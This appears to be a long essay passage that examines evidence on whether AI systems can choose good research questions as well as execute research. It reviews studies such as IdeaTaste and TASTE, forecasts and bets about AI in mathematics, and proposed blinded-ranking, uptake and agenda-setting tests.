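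This is the clearest evidence that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study, because the same graders judged both skills in the same proposals. But Snyder's highly cited papers are a hard baseline to beat, because they are the successes of a long career, while the models had to submit every usable attempt. A researcher's ordinary ideas, including the ones dropped after a week, might not beat the models' ideas.

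Models won on design even though a hard baseline should make them look worse there too, but this baseline is probably harder to beat on questions than on design. Some of the papers are decades old, and political scientists have become much stricter about designs since then, while a good question about elections may be as interesting now as it was in 1990. Readers may also cite a paper more for its question than for its method. Ordinary recent papers would therefore be a fairer comparison, and the gap between the two skills might be smaller.

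Hall and Myers also found that their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that question quality in political science may not be a meaningful target, or that people may value a question because a person asked it. The second suggestion is less likely to explain the scores, because the graders did not know who had asked each question. The first is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the claim that a question matters only because researchers decide that it does.

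### Proposals and the papers that came later

Researchers can compare AI proposals with what people went on to study, instead of asking for anyone's opinion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models access to the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from the first eight months of 2026. Another language model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared features such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer kinds of agreement counted for more.

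Human papers seldom match one another on this measure, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area. The AI proposals reached only about 18% of the human level, and about 26% on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. Most of the six models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

Zhong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Hall and Myers. Zhong's group thinks models are better at finding a problem than at working out a concrete approach to it, because the models' proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans.

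But human papers show the same pattern, since many teams can work on the same problem with different approaches. About 28% of human papers on machine learning systems shared a problem with a closely related paper, and 4% shared an approach. When the researchers gave one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a topic, its proposals matched 1.8% of human papers on the problem and 0.1% on the approach. That is 6% of the human level for problems and about 3% for approaches. Llama 4 Scout, the other model with a published breakdown, stayed at roughly a third of the human level throughout.

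The models also covered a wide range of tasks mainly when researchers supplied the topics. In research on automating science, DeepSeek agents that picked their own topics worked on 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 in an equal number of human papers. Agents that received topics from the researchers, drawn in proportion to earlier work, covered 125. When those agents could also read one another's proposals, they covered 192. These results support Hall and Myers's finding more than Zhong and colleagues' own conclusion.

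Matching later papers is a doubtful measure of taste because it gives low scores to good ideas that nobody pursued. Thurston's geometrization conjecture was so unfashionable that it would probably have matched almost nothing other topologists published in the next eight months. The measure can also give high scores to poor ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

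Zhong and colleagues collected those ratings to check for this problem. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. Proposals that matched no paper scored almost as well overall as those that did (37.9 against 39.2), but reviewers thought them less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). So the unmatched proposals were not, on average, excellent ideas that researchers had overlooked. A few of them could still be excellent, and a few may be all that a research programme needs. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, against 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the proposals' scores.

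### A narrower range of ideas

In July 2026, Chen, Zhao and Cohan examined whether language models keep proposing similar ideas, even when each idea is reasonable, in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to each. Nine language models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and proposed a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

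Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with between 47.1% and 64.2% for the nine models. Chen and colleagues measured the overall spread by normalised entropy,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₇ log *p*₇) / log 7,

where *p*₁ to *p*₇ are the shares of the seven kinds. *H* is 1 if all seven are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. For motivations, it was 0.93 for people and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models. For methods, it was 0.92 for people and between 0.72 and 0.88 for the models. The models were therefore narrower in their reasons for doing a study than in their ways of doing it. Letting a model reason at length made it narrower still. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

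Poincaré and Shor both prized connections between distant fields, but a proposal to connect two fields is worth little unless a connection exists. In one-sentence summaries of the ideas, "integrate" was the main verb for 34% of the ideas from two of the models and about 2% of the human ones. People more often replaced one part of an existing method, or separated two things that others had treated as one. A system that proposes to integrate something a third of the time may be following a template, even if it is otherwise sensible.

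The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets each model against thousands of authors. Any one mathematician's questions would probably look narrow by this standard too. The comparison also measures the variety of ideas, not their worth. The models' narrowness would still matter if many researchers used the same few models, especially as different models seem to produce similar ideas. Given the same earlier studies, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas more similar to each other than to the human idea.

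### Choosing between proposals

A system with a narrow range of ideas could still be useful if it recognised good ideas, including other people's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, measures this skill. An AI system wrote short proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored both proposals with strong confidence and put one at least two points above the other. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

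Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 models agreed between 41% and 59% of the time, which is within the range that guessing could produce on so few pairs.

This tests the selection of whole proposals rather than questions alone, since the researchers were told to weigh the question and the approach about equally. In a more directly relevant experiment, Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important. The answers correlated strongly with the models' own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgements of novelty came closer to the researchers' preferences, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. So the models relied on a sense of importance that the researchers mostly did not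 share.

Some of the models' errors look easier to fix. When two proposals answered the same prompt, the models tended to favour the one that followed the prompt more closely, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the prompt raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in a meeting that selected projects for a research fellowship. They had chosen the two from 40 that an AI system wrote. One ranked 37th out of 74, about midway among proposals by professional researchers, and the other came last. The selectors did not notice that an AI had written either of them. Two proposals prove little, particularly when people had done much of the selecting.

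### How disagreement hides a real difference

The safety researchers reached 77% agreement only after discussion and filtering. When they scored proposals alone, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, and keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it further.

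Low agreement makes a real advantage look smaller than it is. Suppose that researchers' questions really are better than an AI system's in a fraction *a* of all pairs, and that a judge recognises the better question with probability *q*. A researcher's question wins if it is better and the judge is right, or if it is worse and the judge is wrong. Its win rate is

*w* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

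If the judges make their mistakes independently, two of them will agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The table shows the case where the researchers' questions are really better in 80% of pairs. The last column gives the number of independent comparisons at which the win rate would typically be two standard errors from 50%, a common threshold for ruling out a tie.

| How often a judge is right | How often two judges agree | Researchers' win rate | Comparisons needed |
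|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 11 |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 31 |
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 278 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

If judges are right 60% of the time, an advantage of 80 to 20 appears as 56 to 44, which a test with a hundred comparisons could easily miss.

Baig and colleagues found something like the last row in a separate comparison, where AI proposals won about 50% of the time against paraphrased human ones. They attribute this apparent parity mostly to noise, because the judges also agreed with one another only about half the time. These judges had neither discussed the proposals nor said how confident they were.

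Random disagreement among graders pulls a win rate towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot explain why most models lost to Snyder's papers on the value of the question. If all the graders had been guessing, about half of the models should have come out ahead. Some of the graders, perhaps the AI ones, must have shared a preference for Snyder's questions, and the real gap may be larger than the measured one. That preference may not be correct, however, since AI graders could share a bias.

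The formula also shows that Hall and Myers could measure design better than questions. When *q* is above one half, *w* can't be greater than *q*, so GPT-6.2 Astra could win 93% of comparisons on design only if the graders favoured the same kind of design at least 93% of the time. Judges seem to agree on what makes a design convincing, and developers can train a model towards such a standard. The verifiability explanation would therefore predict the progress on design and the slower progress on questions.

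Errors in the researchers' labels also limit the score a perfect model could get. If the safety researchers who supplied the preferences and those who checked them were equally reliable, agreement of 77% would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A model that always recognised the better proposal would then score only 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to being right about 64% of the time. This correction is small, so label errors account for little of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

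More judges help if their errors are independent. A majority of 25 judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 85% of the time. But voting works less well when people want different things from research. In the recorded discussions between safety researchers, 23% of disagreements arose mainly from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of those. Another 21% arose mainly because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A vote would show which weighting is most popular, but no experiment could show that it is right.

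Some researchers use the published record instead of judges. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures papers by how quickly they gather citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on records of where papers in eight social sciences were published and the tier of each journal. Such records provide a definite measure every time, but the measure also reflects the habits and fashions of the people who cite papers and edit journals.

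### From these fields to mathematics

These studies support the view that AI is better at executing research than at choosing what to study, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Comparing the 2.3-fold advantage in designing experiments with the near-chance scores on safety proposals proves little, because the two tests differ in field, experts, models and scoring. Only SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's test, measures both skills side by side, and its baseline probably exaggerates the gap between them.

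The finding about execution carries over to mathematics easily, since AI systems already prove theorems that experts could not. Selection is harder to predict. Mathematicians may be better judges of questions than political scientists are, because they largely share standards for finished theorems. A question about American politics matters partly because of current events, and a safety proposal depends on guesses about AI systems that nobody has built. The worth of a mathematical question depends more on what it connects to, which doesn't change with the news. If mathematicians did agree more about which questions are worth studying, developers would have a clearer target for training, and the gap between AI and researchers might close sooner than in political science.

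Other differences make mathematical questions harder to judge. A proposal in political science or machine learning comes with a plan, so a judge can see roughly how the work would go and what each result would mean. A mathematician who poses a question often has no idea how anyone could answer it. Researchers in the other fields also learn sooner whether a choice was sensible, because an experiment may take hours or months, while the Erdős–Turán conjecture took 39 years to prove.

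An AI that chooses questions well in one field may not do so in another. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators writes that it is unclear how well training on one hard-to-verify research test would carry over to others, and that today's models would probably be much stronger if such training carried over easily. An AI that learned to pick excellent machine learning experiments might therefore still have to learn from mathematicians, or from mathematics itself, which theorems are worth looking for.

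## Observations that would tell the two forecasts apart

People who forecast AI's progress in mathematics have lately been wrong mostly by being too cautious. Litt's record is unusually clear because he bet on his forecast. In March 2025 he bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by itself by 2030. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, which implies that Litt saw a 25% chance of losing.

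In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Litt said that 25% now felt a little low. He described models' abilities as very uneven. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a published result close to the one they needed and added a step or two. He predicted that AI would not solve any of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems without human help in the next ten years, and he put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that time at about 15%. That September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in 88 hours by Patel's account. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

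In February, Litt said he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, although no AI system had met the condition. He told Be Giant that he had assumed a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but that AI's best work covers only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

By September, Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumed that AI will soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all of mathematics. He granted that AI "arguably" lags behind people at building theories and asking questions, but advised mathematicians not to plan around this gap, because universities adapt more slowly than models improve. His assumption bears on question selection, but it is meant for planning and has no date. He came closer to a date in August, in a scenario where models conjecture and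 build theories from 2029, though he said explicitly that it was not a prediction.

His interview with Epoch AI is more useful here because he listed what would impress him: an interesting new definition, a good question or newly conjectured phenomenon, some theory building, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. He thought none of these had happened yet. AI has since arguably produced such a technique, in the strange code behind the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but there is no equally clear case of a definition, a question or a theory. Both explanations would have predicted that the technique would come first, so this order doesn't favour either of them.

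### Forecasts about AI in general

Patel's forecast moved further than Litt's. In an earlier interview, summarised by Limitless Podcast, he suggested a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) by 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls that he had argued for the past year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

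"Every field" includes mathematics, and the best mathematicians choose good questions, so the forecast implies that AI will too. But Patel's argument doesn't depend on any evidence about choosing questions. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions, and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also thinks AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does, because developers care much more about whether a new training method works than whether it adds to a theory.

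On this account, AI speeds up AI research, and the faster research supplies whatever abilities are missing. Optimists could argue from this premise instead of assuming that fruitfulness can be verified or that skill at proving carries over to choosing questions. But automated researchers could hardly improve a system's choice of mathematical questions without some way to tell that the choices had improved. They might avoid this problem by finding a much better general method of learning, which would help with everything at once.

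Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI within three years at 10 to 20%, because he doubts that better AI could keep making much more progress with a fixed supply of computing power and data. His date has probably moved closer, since an earlier podcast episode with him and Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (Metacast), though that title may not reflect his median at the time.

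Erdil's forecast concerns ability in general. If full automation includes mathematical research, he must think there is at least a 50% chance that AI will choose mathematical questions well by 2040. His median supports neither forecast, because it is consistent with expecting AI to reach that point in 2028 or in 2039. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) makes an equally general prediction that mathematicians who call AI overhyped will soon look naïve.

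### Bets on mathematics

The bet between Litt and Besiroglu also became a public forecasting question. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The system gets no detailed guidance about the mathematics and may spend $100,000 on computing per paper, and Litt judges the result. In spring 2026 traders put the chance of success at 63%. A system could win by disproving one well-known conjecture after another, which is only the first step of the ladder from solving to originating. Litt came to regard the bet as a very poor proxy for whether AI has overtaken mathematicians. He told Epoch AI that some of his colleagues already produce *Annals* papers far more easily than he does, but that there are still theorems he is better placed to prove.

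Other bets have the same limitation. For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges will decide whether AI agents did most of the work behind leading AI papers after a person gave them a single high-level goal, so a person still picks the goal. Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper*, a bet on whether Tao would publish a paper acknowledging a result that AI had solved, resolved "yes" in November. To bet on question selection, people would have to agree in advance on what counts as a good question.

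### What each version of the two views predicts

The two explanations come in several versions, and few of their supporters have committed to dates. The table gives a reasonable reading of what each version implies. Graffiti reached step 4 decades ago in a format Fajtlowicz had chosen, so here a question counts towards step 4 only if the system also chose what kind of question to ask.

| Version | Step 3: variants of known questions | Step 4: new questions that experts adopt | Step 5: a research programme |
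|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability, narrow: developers keep today's verifiers | Common by end of 2027, routine by end of 2030 | Isolated cases by 2027, still isolated by 2030 | None by 2027 or 2030 |
| Verifiability, broad: developers learn to score fruitfulness | The same | Several by 2027, common by 2030 | None by 2027, probably one by 2030 |
| Taste, missing data | The same | Isolated by 2027, common by 2030 if developers collect records of dropped questions | None by 2027, possible by 2030 on the same condition |
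| Taste, slow feedback | The same | Isolated by 2027, several by 2030 | None by 2027 or 2030 |
| Taste, conferred value | The same | Depends at both dates on whether mathematicians accept AI's questions | None by 2027, and by 2030 only if mathematicians want one |

Step 3 can't distinguish the two forecasts at either date. Step 5 can't distinguish them before 2030, because a programme needs time to attract other mathematicians. Until the end of 2027, only the step 4 column is informative.

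The narrow verifiability reading and the slow-feedback claim predict almost the same thing, although they belong to opposing explanations. If AI still had no research programme at the end of 2030, we would learn something about the forecasts but very little about which explanation was right. To decide between the explanations, we would need to know what developers changed just before a system's questions improved. An improvement after training on records of dropped questions would support the missing-data claim. An improvement after only more training on proofs would suggest that skill at proving carries over to choosing questions. AI companies publish little about their training, so outsiders might see the improvement without knowing its cause.

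The conferred-value row is conditional because mathematicians partly control the outcome, and Braverman urges them to decide what should happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen to it. Any test that relies on mathematicians' choices must therefore separate their opinion of a question from their opinion of AI.

### Blinded ranking by experts

First Proof has not yet proposed a concrete test for good conjectures, but mathematicians could run a fairly simple one with 40 specialists, four in each of ten fields. Each specialist writes ten unpublished questions that they would be glad to see someone start on. An AI system proposes 40 questions in each field, choosing them itself from any longer list it generates. Pairing the questions at random within each field gives 400 pairs of one human and one AI question. For each pair, two specialists who did not write the human question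 each say which question they would rather spend the next six months on, since step 4 requires experts to give their own time. At half an hour per judgement, each specialist would spend about ten hours judging.

The measure is the share of judgements that favour the AI question. A sensible threshold is 45%, provided the two judges agree on at least 60% of the pairs. The agreement condition rules out a tie produced by guessing. If the human questions were better in 80% of pairs, judges who agreed 60% of the time would prefer the AI question in about 37% of judgements. With 400 pairs, chance would typically shift that figure by two or three points, so it would rarely reach 45%.

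The main confounder is that experts may favour or avoid AI work. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewers correctly guessed that most of the AI proposals were AI-written. One language model should therefore rewrite every question in the same style, and the human authors should confirm that the rewrites keep their meaning. The organisers could also include some pairs of human-written questions and tell the judges that one question in each pair came from AI. If the falsely labelled questions lost more often than chance would explain, the judges would be reacting to the label.

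Even a well-run ranking measures how interesting questions seem, not how fruitful they are. Epoch AI asked Litt how far to trust a mathematician who is 80% sure how an open problem will turn out, and he answered that such opinions do only slightly better than chance. For a long time, he said, number theorists all believed that the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has, could be arbitrarily large. He thinks a majority may now believe it has an upper limit. Experts who are this unsure whether a conjecture is true will often misjudge what would follow from it.

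### Uptake after a fixed delay

Litt suggested to Epoch AI that people could judge whether a proof contains a new idea by waiting five years and counting the results others have proved with it. His example was the proof of a conjecture over finite fields, which introduced the polynomial method and led to a lot of later work. The same approach would work for questions, and it comes much closer to measuring fruitfulness.

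In one possible test, the organisers would publish 600 questions, half from mathematicians and half from an AI system, matched by field and written in the same format. They would keep the authorship sealed until the end. Three years later, they would count the questions that at least two independent groups had built on. An answer alone should not count, because someone could run a theorem-proving system on the whole list and quickly settle many of the questions. To have built on a question, a group would have to use it or its answer in other work, or develop a technique for it that proves something else.

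That last condition matters because of a distinction Litt draws between *sources* and *sinks*. A source is a conjecture that implies other interesting results, while a sink implies little but requires people to understand something new to prove it. If the organisers counted only consequences, they would give sinks no credit, yet the Erdős–Turán question was valuable largely for the techniques people invented to answer it.

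Suppose that two groups build on 60 of the 300 human questions (20%). The AI questions would pass with 45 successes, three quarters of the human total. If the AI questions were only half as fruitful as the human ones, about 30 would succeed, give or take five, so they would be unlikely to pass by luck.

A three-year wait is a compromise. For questions published by the end of 2027, it would give a result by the end of 2030, while Litt's five years would run past 2031, the last year that counts as "soon". But three years is very short for mathematics. According to a chapter heading in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the verdict on a conceptual breakthrough can take up to a century. The test would therefore miss questions, from AI or people, that take longer than three years to prove fruitful. This would be unfair to AI only if its best questions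 took longer than people's.

Publicity is the main confounder. If a company announced that its model had posed a great question, the announcement would lead many people to work on it whatever its quality, and lead others to refuse. Keeping the questions' authorship secret would prevent most of this, as long as the company stays silent for three years. The organisers would also have to exclude groups that let an AI system choose which questions to pursue, because a model may well favour questions that a similar model wrote.

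Another difficulty is that mathematicians who already refuse to discuss unfinished work are unlikely to contribute their best questions. The human half of the list might therefore be weaker than the questions they keep for themselves, which would favour the AI system.

### A model that sets its own agenda

The useful comparison keeps the AI system's solving ability fixed and changes only who chooses the questions. A system that picks its own conjectures and resolves them gives little evidence for either forecast, since Codex users already produce papers that way.

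In each of 40 fields, the organisers would run the same model three times with the same budget. In one run, the model chooses its own questions and may change them as it learns. In another, it follows an agenda set by a specialist, who may revise it at fixed intervals. In the third, it works on problems drawn at random from published lists. At $100,000 per run, the amount Besiroglu and Litt allowed per paper, the 120 runs would cost $12 million. A budget of $10,000 per run is more practical and is still almost twice what Li and colleagues spent on reasoning calls in the Grothendieck project. The total would then be $1.2 million.

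Three other specialists in each field would read the resulting reports without knowing who had set the agenda, and choose by majority the one they would rather build on. The test would count the fields in which the model's own agenda beats the specialist's, and 16 out of 40 would be a reasonable threshold. If the specialist's agenda had a three-in-four chance of winning in each field, the model would win ten fields, give or take three. If the two were equally good, it would win about 20. The model's agendas should also clearly beat the random problems, because otherwise its choices add nothing to its ability to solve problems.

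Human filtering is the main confounder. A developer could steer the agenda through the prompt, or run the model 500 times and report the best 40. The organisers should therefore publish the prompt in advance and every run afterwards. They should also tell the judges not to score agendas by the number of theorems proved, or a model could win by choosing questions it can readily answer.

This test would also show whether a system can develop an idea of its own. Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians learn about a new object by playing with it and working out examples. He thought models could not do this, because developers had to train a new model for it to really learn a new subject. If he is still right, a system might define something promising in the first week and be no better at using it in the tenth. It would then remain on step 4, however good its individual questions were.

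### How far an observation should move the odds

Suppose someone gives even odds to "soon" and "lasting", leaving aside the possibility that the first programme appears between 2032 and 2036. An AI system then passes the uptake test. If a pass was 60% likely on the first forecast and 15% likely on the second, Bayes' rule gives

P(soon | pass) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.30 / 0.375 = 80%.

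The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, 60/15 or 4, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1. A failure would have been 40% likely on the first forecast and 85% likely on the second, so it would lower the probability of "soon" to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.85), or 32%.

Confounders weaken a result as evidence by raising its probability under the forecast that makes it less likely. If the company leaked the authorship and publicity alone could get a mediocre list past the threshold, a pass might be 40% likely even under the pessimistic forecast. A pass would then raise the probability of "soon" only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40), or 60%.

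Suppose AI proves another famous conjecture in 2027, such as the Hodge conjecture, which is also on the Millennium list. Someone who expects a lasting gap in choosing questions has no reason to expect AI to stop solving posed problems. They might have put the chance of such a proof at 85%, and an optimist at 90%, since a proof is a slight sign that AI is improving quickly in general. The probability of "soon" then rises from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.85), or 51%. Ten such proofs would raise it to 64% only if each were independent evidence, and they would not be, because both sides would expect the rest after the first few.

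Even a surprising result does little to tell the two forecasts apart if both considered it almost equally unlikely. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. If an optimist had given a proof in 2026 a 5% chance and a pessimist 4%, the proof would have raised the probability of "soon" from 50% to only 56%.
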